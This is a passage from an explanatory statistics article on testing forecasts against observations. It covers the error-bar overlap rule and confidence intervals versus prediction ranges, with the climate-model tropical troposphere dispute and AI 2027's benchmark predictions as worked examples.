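### Redrawing the ranges at 83%

Another fix is to keep the overlap rule and shorten the ranges until it gives the right answer. With two equal standard errors, z reaches 1.96 when the estimates are 2.77 standard errors apart. For the ranges to just touch at that distance, each arm must be half as long, or 1.386 standard errors. Ranges with arms of that length have a confidence level of 83.4%. Maghsoodloo and Huang give 83.4224%, but the extra digits hardly matter when judging by eye.

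Simulations in *Contrasting Diversity Values* support the arithmetic. In 10,000 comparisons of samples from identical populations, 95% ranges overlapped 99.5% of the time, while 84% ranges overlapped 95.4% of the time, close to the intended 95%. Ranges of 76% best matched a difference test at the 90% level.

In the running example, the 83% forecast range is 86 to 114. A's range becomes 108 to 136, which still overlaps the forecast range, and B's becomes 115 to 135, which doesn't. The repaired rule therefore gives the same result as the difference test for both, but it has three weaknesses.

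One is that 83% is correct only for equal standard errors. The general multiplier is

1.96 × √(1 + k²) / (1 + k)

where k is the ratio of the two standard errors. For B, k is 0.7 and the right level is 84%, so the discrepancy is trivial. If one standard error is four times the other, the level should be 89%, and if it is ten times the other, 93%. Someone who uses 83% ranges regardless will raise false alarms about 9% and 13% of the time in those two cases. On a graph with several results of different precision, no single level is right for every pair.

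Correlated errors also change the required level. Jolliffe and Ebert, in *How do I know whether one forecast system performs significantly better*, consider two weather models forecasting the same temperatures for 59 days. Model 1 misses by 3.8 degrees on average and Model 2 by 2.9. The 95% ranges for these averages, 3.21 to 4.39 and 2.26 to 3.54, overlap. But a day that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other, and the correlation between their misses is 0.2. The difference of 0.9 has a margin of only 0.77 either side, so Model 2 is significantly better. (The calculation treats the days as independent. If a bad day tends to follow a bad day, the margin should be wider.)

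When the two standard errors are equal and the errors are uncorrelated, 83% ranges that just touch correspond to a z of 1.96. That level falls to about 78% if the correlation is 0.2 and to 67% if it is 0.5, and it rises to 91% if the correlation is −0.5. A graph of the two ranges doesn't show the correlation.

Cumming's own objection is that readers will misunderstand the bars. Most people take an unfamiliar error bar for a 95% interval, and perhaps only an "alert and strong-willed reader" would remember that it is something else. The label can make this worse. *Beliefs about Lying and Spreading of Dishonesty*, a study of cheating in dice games, uses the formula with k to draw bars that separate when p is 5% or less. It calls them "adjusted 95% confidence intervals", although for two equal standard errors the formula produces an 83% interval. A reader who skips the explanation will think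 the averages are known more precisely than they are.

Cumming also describes a graphical method by Sall that keeps the 95% level and works for any widths. You draw a circle around each estimate, with the arm of its 95% range as the radius. If the circles cross at a right angle, z is exactly 1.96, because the two radii and the gap form the same right triangle as before. If they cross at a shallower angle or don't meet, the difference is significant. For the forecast and B, the radii are 19.6 and 13.7, so the circles would cross at a right angle if the gap were 23.9. The actual gap is 25, so B is outside.

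Looking at a graph repeatedly while the data come in raises the chance of seeing a false separation at some point. *Visual tests using several safe confidence intervals* (2025) constructs intervals for which checking the overlap is a valid test even with repeated looks. One intended use is comparing algorithms.

### How well researchers read error bars

The best-known study of this question is *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (2005), by Belia, Fidler, Williams and Cumming. They invited researchers who had published journal articles in psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medicine to a website that showed two averages with error bars. The participants adjusted the figure until they judged the difference to be just significant at p = 0.05, and 473 of them gave usable answers.

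R-bloggers' *How to tell when error bars correspond to a significant p-value* (2012) reports that participants placed 95% confidence intervals too far apart, with an average placement corresponding to p = 0.009. That is close to the point where the ranges just touch, so on average these researchers behaved much as if they were applying the overlap rule. They placed standard error bars too close together, at p = 0.109. The three disciplines did equally badly.

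The participants were volunteers, so the results may not represent their fields exactly. Accounts of the study differ on how many participants got the task wrong. *Statistics Done Wrong* says a majority did, while *Revealing undergraduate biology students' conception of variability and error bars within graphing* gives 31.5%. The average placements are more informative than either figure.

There is little direct evidence beyond this study. Lytsy and colleagues reviewed 55 studies of how more than 15,000 students, researchers and professionals interpret statistical results, and they list the overlap mistake as a finding of only two, this one and a set of surveys of 491 Australian students, both from 2005. A related experiment from 2010 gave 330 published researchers two studies with similar results, one statistically significant and one not. Among researchers shown confidence intervals, 95%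 of those who interpreted them without mentioning significance recognised that the studies broadly agreed, compared with 40% of those who mentioned it. Participants chose how to interpret the intervals, so those who did better may simply have known more statistics.

Lanzante went through about a year of the *Journal of Climate* and found 17 articles that used error bars to compare two estimates. Only two applied a correct test. Most of the other 15 drew improper inferences from the bars, and a few were ambiguous, though the conclusions in about a third of the 15 would probably have stood anyway. Cumming reports that Schenker and Gentleman found more than 60 articles in health science journals that used the overlap rule. These counts are old, but *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a guide for authors and reviewers, still lists among the errors to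 correct the belief that overlap means no significant difference.

Lanzante suggests that people make this mistake because they learn to compare a single estimate with a fixed value, such as zero. In that case, checking whether the estimate's error bar reaches the fixed value is a proper test. They then apply the same check to two uncertain estimates, where it no longer works.

A better-designed graph may also reduce people's tendency to treat results just either side of a threshold as very different. B is barely outside the forecast, so a reader should doubt the forecast only slightly more than if z had been 1.9. *Can visualization alleviate dichotomous thinking?* (2020) reports two experiments in which researchers with statistical training rated their confidence in results presented in different ways. Their confidence dropped suddenly around p = 0.05, and adding more visual information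 to the usual confidence interval reduced the drop.

### When the overlap rule is good enough

The overlap rule is quick, needs no arithmetic and works on a published graph whose underlying data are unavailable. Cumming adds that it can be useful when researchers can calculate ranges for two quantities but don't have a convenient test for the difference. When two 95% ranges are clearly separate, readers can conclude without calculation that the two values differ.

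Some researchers use the overlap rule knowing that it is strict. *Short- and medium-term cost effects of non-indicated thyroid diagnostics* compares the health costs of two groups of German patients in each of 20 quarters. It graphs the 95% ranges and explains that non-overlap is a stricter criterion than the formal test, whose results are in an appendix. Strictness has some appeal with 20 comparisons, because if the groups didn't really differ, a test at the 95% level would still produce one false alarm on average. The overlap rule would produce about 0.1 if the standard errors were equal.

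Strictness could also compensate for forecast ranges that are too narrow, as many are, but the overlap rule's strictness varies for reasons unrelated to how much caution the problem calls for. Its extra margin is largest when the two uncertainties are equal and disappears when one of them dominates. Running the difference test with a threshold of 2.77 gives a false-alarm rate of 0.6% in every case.

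If the errors are independent, you need to calculate z only when the observed value is outside the 95% forecast range but the two 95% ranges overlap, as with both A and B. An observation inside the forecast range always passes the difference test, because including the measurement error can only make z smaller, and one whose range doesn't overlap the forecast range always fails.

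## The spread of outcomes and the uncertainty of an average

The difference test works only if the forecast's uncertainty describes how far a single outcome may differ from the forecast. Forecasters often mistakenly supply the uncertainty of an average instead, which is smaller. Averaging many past outcomes, or many runs of a computer model, can give a very precise average even when individual outcomes vary widely. Testing one outcome against the precision of the average makes good forecasts look wrong. A dispute over climate models that began in 2007 was about this mistake, and the dispute continues today in a different form.

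### Two ranges from the same data

Suppose the forecaster's 100 is the average of 25 past outcomes with a standard deviation of 10. The average then has a standard error of 2, so the 95% confidence interval for the true average is about 96 to 104. But the next outcome could easily be 90 or 115. The two ranges have different formulas:

confidence interval for the average = mean ± t × s / √n

forecast range for the next outcome = mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

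Here n is the number of past outcomes, s is their standard deviation and t is the multiplier for the chosen level. At 95%, t is larger than 1.96 because s is an estimate. The multiplier is 2.78 for 5 outcomes, 2.06 for 25 and 1.98 for 100.

The second formula comes from adding variances, as in the difference test. The next outcome differs from the true average by about s, which contributes s² to the variance. The forecaster's average differs from the true average by about s/√n, which contributes s²/n. The sum is s²(1 + 1/n). More data shrinks s²/n toward zero but does not shrink s².

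The table shows both ranges for an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10.

| Past outcomes | 95% confidence interval for the average | 95% forecast range for the next outcome | Next outcomes inside the confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88 to 112 | 70 to 130 | 68% |
| 19 | 95 to 105 | 78 to 122 | 36% |
| 25 | 96 to 104 | 79 to 121 | 31% |
| 100 | 98 to 102 | 80 to 120 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 99.4 to 100.6 | 80 to 120 | 5% |

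Anyone who tests single outcomes against the confidence interval will therefore reject correct forecasts more often as the data improve. In the running example, using 2 instead of 10 as the forecast's uncertainty would raise z from 1.56 to 2.16 for measurement A and from 2.05 to 3.43 for B. Both would then fall outside the forecast.

If the forecast is for the average of m future outcomes, the square root becomes √(1/m + 1/n). For the average of the next 25 outcomes, based on 25 past ones, the range is 94 to 106. As m grows, the range approaches the confidence interval, so the narrow interval is approximately right for the average of many outcomes. Climate models can be tested against only one Earth, so for them m is 1.

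### What climate models predicted for the tropics

The troposphere is the lowest layer of the atmosphere and extends to about 16 km in the tropics. Climate models predict that when the tropical surface warms, the air several kilometres up warms more. Warmer air at the surface holds more water vapour, which releases heat when it rises and condenses. RealClimate's *Tropical tropospheric trends* (2007), a blog post by climate scientists, shows one model producing much the same pattern whether the warming comes from doubled carbon dioxide or from a sun 2% stronger.

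Satellites have tracked the temperature of the troposphere since late 1978 by measuring microwaves that oxygen molecules emit. Several groups have turned these measurements into temperature records, including the University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH) and the California company Remote Sensing Systems (RSS). Each group makes its own corrections for drifting orbits and differences between successive satellites, and the results differ considerably. Weather balloons provide other records, which need corrections for changes in instruments and launch sites. In the early 2000s, most of these records implied that the tropical troposphere had cooled slightly, according to *Fact Sheet for “Consistency of Modelled and Observed Temperature Trends”* (Santer, Thorne and colleagues, 2008).

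In December 2007, David Douglass, John Christy, Benjamin Pearson and Fred Singer published a statistical test of the mismatch. They compared the average warming trend from 22 models with observed trends and concluded that models and observations "disagree to a statistically significant extent". Singer later wrote that the result "clearly falsifies the hypothesis of anthropogenic greenhouse warming". That wouldn't follow even from a sound test, because models predict extra warming aloft whatever warms the surface. A missing pattern would point to an error in the models' physics or in the temperature records, but wouldn't show what had warmed the surface.

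RealClimate objected within days that Douglass and colleagues had used the wrong uncertainty. In October 2008, Santer, Thorne and 15 colleagues published a full reply, *Consistency of modelled and observed temperature trends in the tropical troposphere*.

### Reproducing the two results

Santer and colleagues used 49 runs of 19 models, all of which were also in Douglass and colleagues' larger set. A trend here is the slope of a straight line through monthly temperatures from January 1979 to December 1999, in °C per decade. These are the trends for the lower troposphere, up to about 8 km:

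| | Trend | Uncertainty | What the uncertainty describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 19 models | 0.215 | 0.092 | Standard deviation between models |
| RSS satellite record | 0.166 | 0.132 | Standard error of the trend |
| UAH satellite record | 0.060 | 0.138 | Standard error of the trend |

Douglass and colleagues divided the spread between models by the square root of the number of models minus one. With 19 models, this gives 0.092/√18, or 0.0217, as the standard error of the models' average. The RSS trend is 0.049 below that average, which is 2.25 standard errors. The UAH trend is 0.155 below it, or 7.16 standard errors. Both appear to be outside the models' prediction. (The reply prints the formula with √19, which gives 2.32 and 7.34. McIntyre and McKitrick (2009), in *An updated comparison of model ensemble and observed temperature trends*, found that √18 reproduces the published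 figures.)

This test treats the observed trend as exact. Santer and colleagues added its standard error in quadrature, which gives a combined uncertainty of √(0.0217² + 0.132²), or 0.134, for RSS and √(0.0217² + 0.138²), or 0.140, for UAH. The standardised differences drop to 0.37 for RSS and 1.11 for UAH, and neither is close to significant. For a thicker layer that reaches 18 km, the same change reduced the standardised difference from 2.48 to 0.44 for RSS and from 6.78 to 1.19 for UAH.

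The standard errors of the satellite trends are so large because of natural variability, mainly El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, and its cool counterpart, La Niña. Even perfect measurements would barely reduce these errors. The aim is to estimate the trend that greenhouse gases, volcanoes and other outside influences produced, and a few strong El Niños can shift the measured 21-year trend well away from it.

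Natural variability also persists from month to month, so 252 monthly temperatures contain much less information than 252 independent ones. In the RSS record, the correlation between one month's departure from the trend line and the next month's is 0.884. Santer and colleagues calculated the effective number of independent months as

252 × (1 − 0.884) / (1 + 0.884) ≈ 16

For UAH, a similar adjustment raises the standard error from 0.031 to 0.138. Without it, z would be about 4.1, and the record would still contradict the models. The conclusion about UAH therefore depends on both making the adjustment and counting the observation's uncertainty. McIntyre and McKitrick accepted that both were necessary, but noted that temperatures may have a longer memory than this formula assumes.

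The corrected test has little power. With an uncertainty of 0.14 and so few effective months, the gap between models and satellites would have to be about 0.3 to count as significant. For a gap that large, the satellites would have had to show the tropics cooling by nearly 0.1 °C per decade. McIntyre and McKitrick pointed out that, with the same uncertainty, neither satellite trend can be distinguished from zero.

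### Why one history cannot match an average

One of the 19 models, from Japan's Meteorological Research Institute, shows the problem without satellite data. The researchers ran it five times over the same period with the same physics and outside influences, changing only the starting state of the atmosphere and ocean. The five trends were 0.042, 0.348, 0.277, 0.362 and 0.371.

The five runs average 0.280, but any single run could be far from that. The lowest run happened to have El Niños near the beginning and middle and a La Niña at the end, which flattened its line. Averaging the runs smooths out such chance timing, but the observed record still includes its effects because the Earth has had only one history.

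The standard deviation of the five trends is 0.138, so the standard error of their average is 0.062. The 95% confidence interval for the average, with t at 2.78, is 0.11 to 0.45, and it excludes the run with a trend of 0.042. By the logic of the 2007 test, this model would be inconsistent with itself. The forecast range for another run is −0.14 to 0.70, wide enough for all five. (It is this wide partly because five runs are too few to estimate the spread well.)

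RealClimate made the same point with all 49 runs. The runs' trends ranged from −0.07 to 0.426, with a standard deviation of 0.113, and the middle 80% lay between 0.036 and 0.35. Both satellite trends are inside that range. Douglass and colleagues' formula would have allowed only 0.06 on either side of the average.

Calculating the two ranges from the 19 models' averages gives similar results. The confidence interval for the overall average is about 0.17 to 0.26, with RSS on the edge and UAH far outside. The forecast range for one more model is 0.02 to 0.41 and includes both. Adding the satellite trends' standard errors to this second range would count some of the natural variability twice, because the spread between models already includes it. Only errors in the satellite measurements would need to be added.

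### Testing the tests on random data

Santer and colleagues also tried both methods on data for which they knew the right answer. They generated series of 252 random monthly values with no built-in trend and about the same month-to-month persistence and variability as the satellite records. They treated one series as the "observations" and the rest as the "models", ran the tests, and then did the same with each of the other series as the observations. They repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times. Since the same process had generated every series, a test at the 95% level should have found a significant difference about 5% of the time.

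Douglass and colleagues' test found a difference 65% of the time with 19 series and 84% of the time with 100. The corrected version's rate stayed within one or two percentage points of 5%.

These results are almost exactly what the formulas predict. The table of ranges above implies that 64% of new outcomes land outside a confidence interval based on 19 values, and 84% land outside one based on 100. Gavin Schmidt, one of the 17 scientists, wrote in *Tropical tropospheric trends again (again)* (2008) that the test wrongly rejects 16 valid comparisons in 20. That rate applies to the largest samples, and for 19 models it is about 13 in 20.

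In the random data, comparing the series in pairs produced false alarms about 6% of the time with the persistence adjustment and over 60% of the time without it.

### Two questions about the same models

Santer and colleagues asked separately whether a single model run could look like the observed record and whether the models' average response to outside influences matches the underlying response in that record. The earlier paper had treated these as one question.

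The test for the first question compared each of the 49 runs with each satellite record, allowing for the uncertainty in both trends. Even perfect models would fail about 2 or 3 of the 49 comparisons by chance at the 95% level. For the lower troposphere, none of the runs differed significantly from RSS and one differed from UAH.

Commenters at the sceptical blog Climate Audit objected that this sort of test rewards bad models. Under the post *Santer et al 2008*, one reader pointed out that adding one model that warms far too much and another that warms far too little would make almost any observation "consistent" with the group. The objection is fair, because consistency with a wide range is only weak evidence that the models are good. It applies less to the second question, because the spread between models is divided by √18 to get the uncertainty of their average.

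Christy defended the 2007 paper in the same thread. He wrote that it tested the models' average because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate assessment body, used the average as its "best estimate". He also argued that natural variability was irrelevant, because the comparison covered only cases where the models' surface warming matched the observed surface warming. By his reasoning, an El Niño that raised or lowered the surface trend would have done the same to the tropospheric trend.

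The first part of this defence fails, since a best estimate of the underlying trend is not a forecast that the Earth's one history will match it exactly. Schmidt told a reader who made a similar argument that "the observation is not the expected mean". But the second part has some merit. Surface and tropospheric temperatures share most of their El Niño noise, so subtracting one from the other removes much of it, just as a shared error cancels in the difference test.

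Santer and colleagues also ran this more sensitive comparison. Subtracting the tropospheric record from the surface record cut the standard error of the trend from about 0.13 °C per decade to between 0.034 and 0.040. In the models, the lower troposphere warmed on average by 0.085 °C per decade more than the sea surface. With RSS and three sea-surface records, the extra warming was 0.058 to 0.089, and none of these values differed significantly from the models' average. With UAH, the troposphere warmed less than the surface, by 0.018 to 0.049. The difference from the models' average was significant every time, and a fourth surface record, which included land, gave the same result. Depending on the surface record, between 15 and 43 of the 49 individual runs also differed significantly from UAH.

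So the models' agreement with observations depended on which satellite group had made the better corrections. Santer and colleagues preferred RSS, partly because newer balloon records and two other satellite groups agreed better with it. UAH also showed the expected extra warming aloft from month to month and year to year but not over decades, and nobody had proposed a mechanism for this. These reasons are reasonable, but they come from physics and data quality, and the statistical test can't supply them. The abstract is unclear about the UAH result, and *The Consistency of Modeled and Observed Temperature Trends in the Tropical Troposphere* (2009), a critical comment, interpreted the abstract as reporting no significant difference from the models.

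The choice of balloon data mattered as well. Douglass and colleagues used version 1.2 of a record from the University of Vienna, which showed little warming in the tropical troposphere. They also had access to versions 1.3 and 1.4, which showed strong warming at high altitudes. Of the seven balloon records that Santer and colleagues examined, they list three, all recent, whose lower-troposphere trends didn't differ significantly from the models' average.

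### What longer records showed

Critics soon noticed that the reply's main comparisons stopped in 1999. Steve McIntyre, who runs Climate Audit, objected that this put the very strong El Niño of 1998 near the end of the record, where it steepens the observed trend. Santer and colleagues had said they stopped there because most of the model runs ended in 1999.

McIntyre and McKitrick applied the corrected test to satellite data up to the end of 2008, assuming that the models' trends had continued at the same rate. The gap between the models' average and UAH was now significant at the 95% level for both layers of the atmosphere. For the thicker layer, it had been significant in every year since 2003. The gap with RSS was approaching significance in the thicker layer but not in the lower troposphere. They concluded that the claimed resolution was premature, and they were right for the UAH data.

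Part of the change comes from the longer record. If the variability stays the same, the standard error of a trend is roughly proportional to the record length to the power of −1.5. Going from 21 years to 30 cuts it by about 40%, which for UAH would mean a drop from 0.138 to about 0.08. A gap that was not significant in 1999 can therefore become significant without growing.

Santer, Mears and colleagues (2011), in *Separating signal and noise in atmospheric temperature changes*, compared temperature trends of different lengths for the whole globe, where the noise is smaller than in the tropics. Within one version of the RSS record, 10-year trends ranged from −0.05 to 0.44 °C per decade, while 20-year trends ranged only from 0.15 to 0.25. They estimated that identifying human influence on global tropospheric temperature takes at least 17 years of data.

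Adding model runs makes the estimate of the average more precise but doesn't narrow the range for a single history. Adding years of observation narrows that range as well, because El Niños and La Niñas increasingly cancel out. After several decades, much of the remaining spread comes from disagreement between the models, and a gap between the Earth and their average becomes harder to explain by chance.

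### Newer models and the latest evidence

The gap has become plain with a longer record. Po-Chedley, Santer and colleagues (2021), in *Natural variability contributes to model–satellite differences in tropical tropospheric warming*, report that the middle of the tropical troposphere warms about twice as fast in the average model as in the satellite record. Benjamin Santer also led the 2008 reply. Douglass and colleagues were right that the models' average is too warm, although their 2007 test couldn't have shown it.

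McKitrick and Christy, in *Pervasive Warming Bias in CMIP6 Tropospheric Layers*, examined 38 models from CMIP6, the generation of climate models released from about 2019. They found that the excess warming now appears in the global average as well as in the tropics. Roy Spencer, who developed the UAH record with Christy, uses Christy's figures in *Tropical Tropospheric Temperature Trends, 1979-2025* (2026) to call the tropical mismatch an "epic climate model failure".

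But natural variability is still part of the explanation. Po-Chedley and colleagues ran a single model many times and found that its trends for 1979 to 2018 varied widely. The most likely source of this variation is the Pacific, where the pattern of sea-surface warming affects how much heat reaches the upper air. *Robust impact of tropical Pacific SST trends on global and regional circulation* tested this by holding the models' Pacific trends close to the observed ones. Without that constraint, three reconstructions of past temperatures lay almost entirely outside the middle 80% of the models' trends for the northern winter. The constraint improved the match.

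The newest evidence suggests that the Pacific isn't the whole explanation. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (2026), published in November, reports that physics-based models still overestimate upper-level tropical warming by almost a factor of two. Models given observed sea temperatures produce trends of similar size, which shouldn't happen if the ocean's natural swings were the only problem. The paper links the excess to the way models approximate clouds and rising air, and also to the sea temperatures they receive.

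None of this supports Singer's claim about greenhouse warming. *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations*, a review, finds that even the coarse models of the 1970s and 1980s successfully predicted the rise in global average temperature. *Vertical profiles of tropical temperature trends* (Nielsen, Christiansen and colleagues, 2025) states that high-quality observations confirm stronger warming higher up. The disagreement is now about how much stronger that warming is.

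Comparisons of models with observations now usually show the spread of individual runs. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, last updated in January 2026, shows the range that contains 95% of simulations. For CMIP6, it also shows the range using only models whose response to rising carbon dioxide is within the UN panel's likely range. Some CMIP6 models warm faster than the evidence supports, so this screening partly answers the complaint that a few extreme models can make any observation look consistent.

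The same complaint applies to newer climate models that use AI to learn from past weather data. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* reports that some of these models come closer to the observed tropical warming than physics-based models do, but their runs also vary more. For two of them, NeuralGCM and ArchesWeather-V2, the upper-air trends in a group of five runs have a spread of 0.5 °C over 34 years, compared with 0.2 °C for the physics-based models. With a spread that wide, a run that matches the observed trend is weaker evidence that the model is right.

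## Forecasts that come without a range

The difference test needs a standard deviation for the forecast, but many forecasts don't have one. A forecaster may say only "about 100", draw a single line into the future, or write a story in which something happens in a particular month. Anyone testing such a forecast has to get its uncertainty from another source.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might progress from 2025 to superhuman systems in 2027. They included numbers so that people could check it later, and accepted that this meant depicting "one of many possible futures". They predicted that by mid-2025 AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. The best score by then was 74.5%. The prediction had no range, so whether it failed depends on how much error the authors meant to allow.

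### Percentiles published elsewhere

Forecasters who publish a single number sometimes give probabilities elsewhere. Suppose the person who said "about 100" wrote in an appendix that there was a 10% chance of a value below 87 and a 10% chance of one above 113. Those are the ends of an 80% range, which implies a standard deviation of about 10. One percentile is enough if 100 is the middle of the forecast. A 4% chance of 117.5 or more puts that value 1.75 standard deviations above the middle, so the standard deviation is again 17.5 / 1.75 = 10.

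But the published number isn't always the middle of the forecast. *AI 2027* uses the year its authors say was their single most likely for artificial general intelligence, and they say their medians were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander suggests treating the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario". On that reading, the authors gave about an 80% chance that reality would be slower, so a slower reality is hardly evidence against them.

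Misreading a percentile as the middle of a forecast can change the result of a test. If 100 were the 80th percentile of a forecast with a standard deviation of 10, the middle would be about 92. Measurement A, at 122, would then have a z of 2.15 instead of 1.56, so it would fall outside the forecast.

It isn't clear that Alexander's description covers the benchmark predictions, which the authors introduced with "we forecast". The authors did give a range for the events of 2027, and it appears in the copy of the scenario that Manuel posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. They thought the year's progress could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster, taking anywhere from 2.4 months to five years. They gave no confidence level for this range, and they considered their forecasts up to the end of 2026 much better grounded.

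The same group, the AI Futures Project, now publishes full probability distributions. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that in August 2026, the group's most aggressive model-based forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by 1.7 times or more in November. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, then estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The AI Futures Project converts this to 1.7 times, which is outside the forecast's 90% range.

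That is only a containment check, because it treats 1.7 as exact. METR would not be surprised by an overall speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI's share of the speed-up is the same across that range, its contribution is between about 1.2 and 2.4 times, and a value near the bottom of its range would be much less surprising.

### Past errors on similar forecasts

Many forecasting institutions, including the Bank of England and the central banks of Mexico and Chile, put ranges around their economic forecasts. *Enhancing Macroeconomic Forecasts with Uncertainty-Informed Intervals* (Glocker and Kaniovski, 2025) describes the usual method. The institution averages the squares of its past errors at the same forecast horizon and takes the square root. The range is the forecast plus or minus a multiple of the result.

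Suppose the "about 100" forecaster's last five forecasts missed by 4, −12, 9, −14 and 8. The squares average 100, so the typical error is 10 and the 95% range is 80 to 120. (With only five errors to go on, the multiplier should be 2.57 instead of 1.96, which widens the range to 74 to 126.)

Glocker and Kaniovski object that this gives the same width in calm and turbulent times. They propose letting the variance rise and fall with a measure of current uncertainty, such as how many surveyed firms say their future business is hard to predict. If an unusually uncertain year added 44 to the running example's variance of 100, the standard deviation would rise to 12. Measurement B would then have a z of 1.80 and fall inside the forecast.

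Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a small set of past errors for AI benchmarks. It compares the results with the median forecasts from a survey of 421 people, who predicted what the best scores would be at the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Software problems | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 too high |
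| Cybench | Cybersecurity | 62% | 82% | 20 too low |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 too low |
| FrontierMath | Hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 too low |

The typical error is 12.3 points. By that standard, the 10.5-point miss in *AI 2027* was ordinary, at 0.85 typical errors. However, the survey's forecasts were for about a year ahead, and the scenario's was for only about five months. If errors grow with the square root of time, as they did for the share index, the typical error over five months would be about 8 points. The miss would then be 1.3 typical errors, which is still inside a 95% range.

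Four errors are too few to estimate a standard deviation reliably, and nobody knew them when the scenario came out in April 2025. Nobody chose them to make the 85% forecast look better, though. One of the four is for the same benchmark in the same year, but leaving it out raises the typical error slightly, to 13.7.

### Rounding and words such as "about"

A forecaster who says 100 has probably rounded, and the number is consistent with rounding to the nearest 10 or to the nearest 100. If the rounding was to the nearest 10, the original number was between 95 and 105. If every value in that interval is equally likely, the standard deviation is the interval's width divided by √12, or 2.9, and B has a z of 3.3. Rounding to the nearest 100 would give an interval of 50 to 150, a standard deviation of 28.9, and a z of 0.8 for B.

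Rounding shows only how precisely someone reported a forecast, so it gives a minimum for the uncertainty. The four percentage scores that *AI 2027* predicted for benchmarks in 2025 and early 2026 were 65, 80, 85 and 85, which suggests rounding to the nearest 5. That implies a standard deviation of 1.4 points, far smaller than anyone's typical error in forecasting such scores. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, the median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. If that was rounded to a whole number, the unrounded forecast was between 1.5% and 2.5%, but the result was about 0.6%.

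The word "about" has no fixed range, so the best guide is how the same writer uses such words elsewhere. For example, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress at "roughly 65%" of the predicted pace and shows aggregates from 58% to 66%, so "roughly" covers a difference of at least 7 points.

Vague dates cause the same problem. In July 2025, *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025) compared the 85% forecast with the scores then available, since mid-2025 seemed to have arrived. A co-author of the scenario replied that "mid 2025" had meant the end of August, and admitted that nobody had made this clear. Successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model had been gaining about 3.5 points a month on the benchmark, so the six-week difference amounted to about 5 points.

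### How wide the range would have to be

If none of these methods gives a believable width, it's still possible to calculate the narrowest range that would have kept the observation inside. Rearranging the difference test gives

required half-width = √(gap² − observation's half-width²)

with both half-widths at the same level. Measurement A is 22 from the forecast and has a 95% half-width of 19.6, so the forecast needs a half-width of 10. B is 25 away with a half-width of 13.7, so it needs 21. Someone who meant "100, give or take 10" is safe with A, but with B they would have to have meant at least 79 to 121. If the observation's half-width is larger than the gap, the required width is zero, and the observation can't count against even a forecast of exactly 100.

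The reader can then judge whether the forecaster plausibly meant a range that wide. This doesn't settle whether the forecast was right, but it lets readers debate a specific number instead of the meaning of "about".

On SWE-bench Verified, the forecast and the score differ by 10.5 points. If the score is exact, the forecast needed a range of 74.5% to 95.5% to include it. The benchmark's error matters only if the forecast was about something other than the published score.

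If the 85% was a forecast of the best agent's average score over many attempts at the whole benchmark, one run is a noisy measurement of that average. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve setups, with three models, ten times each on all 500 problems. Within a setup, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was usually between 1 and 1.8 points. Using a standard deviation of 1.5 points lowers the required half-width only from 10.5 to 10.1.

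If the forecast was instead about coding skill in general, the 500 problems are a sample from a much larger set. The standard error of a score of 74.5% is then √(0.745 × 0.255 / 500), or 1.9 points, and the required half-width is 9.8. (The 1.9 already includes the variation between runs, so adding the 1.5 would count it twice.)

The answer is about 10 points in each case. Noise of this size matters when gaps are much smaller. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) summarises calculations by Bjarnason and colleagues showing that it takes about 9 runs to detect a 2-point improvement and about 36 to detect a 1-point improvement.

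The definition of "best score" matters much more. A commenter on the July 2025 post listed several definitions, each with a different starting point in the spring. The last two columns show the share of the predicted gain that had happened and the half-width the forecast would need, assuming the scores are exact.

| Which scores count | Start | Best score | Share of predicted gain | Required half-width |
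|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's grading | 72% | 74.5% | 0.19 | 10.5 |
| One attempt per problem, July | 62.4% | 73% | 0.47 | 12 |
| Public leaderboard, July | 65% | 75% | 0.50 | 10 |
| Many parallel attempts, July | 70.3% | 80.2% | 0.67 | 4.8 |

Letting a model try many times and submit its most promising answer can raise its score a lot. One model in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment solved 34.4% of problems on the first attempt, but 52.9% at least once in five attempts. A forecaster who meant a score from many attempts missed by less than 5 points, and one who meant a score from a single attempt missed by 12.

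By the authors' own scoring, agents had already reached 72%, so it is hard to believe that the authors intended the required range of 74.5% to 95.5%. The low end would have meant almost no progress in five months, and few readers would take "85%" to include that. So the prediction missed, although past errors suggest that misses of this size are common and the authors could reasonably have given a range that wide.

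### Ranges supplied after the outcome

A forecaster who learns that the answer is 125 can always say that "about 100" meant 75 to 125. A range chosen afterward to fit the outcome will contain it whether the forecast was good or bad, so it is no evidence for the forecast. A 95% range published in advance tests the forecast, because a bad forecast has a real chance of failing.

Critics can make the same mistake by deciding afterwards that "about 100" allowed only 5 either way. People can also give a verdict without stating any width. *AI 2027* also predicted a score of 65% on OSWorld by August 2025. A model scored 62% at the end of September, and *Checking in on AI-2027* called this 3-point miss "remarkably accurate". But the best score in July had been 45.2%, and an agent scored 70% a few days after the 62%, so a few weeks made the difference between a large miss and a near-perfect hit.

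A range added after the result deserves more weight if its width comes from something the forecaster couldn't adjust to fit, such as an earlier record of errors. Applying the same width to the forecaster's other predictions also helps. Someone who says in hindsight that 85% meant "give or take 10" has to accept the same allowance for the next benchmark, even if a narrower one would make that forecast look more impressive.

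### Grading AI 2027 by its pace

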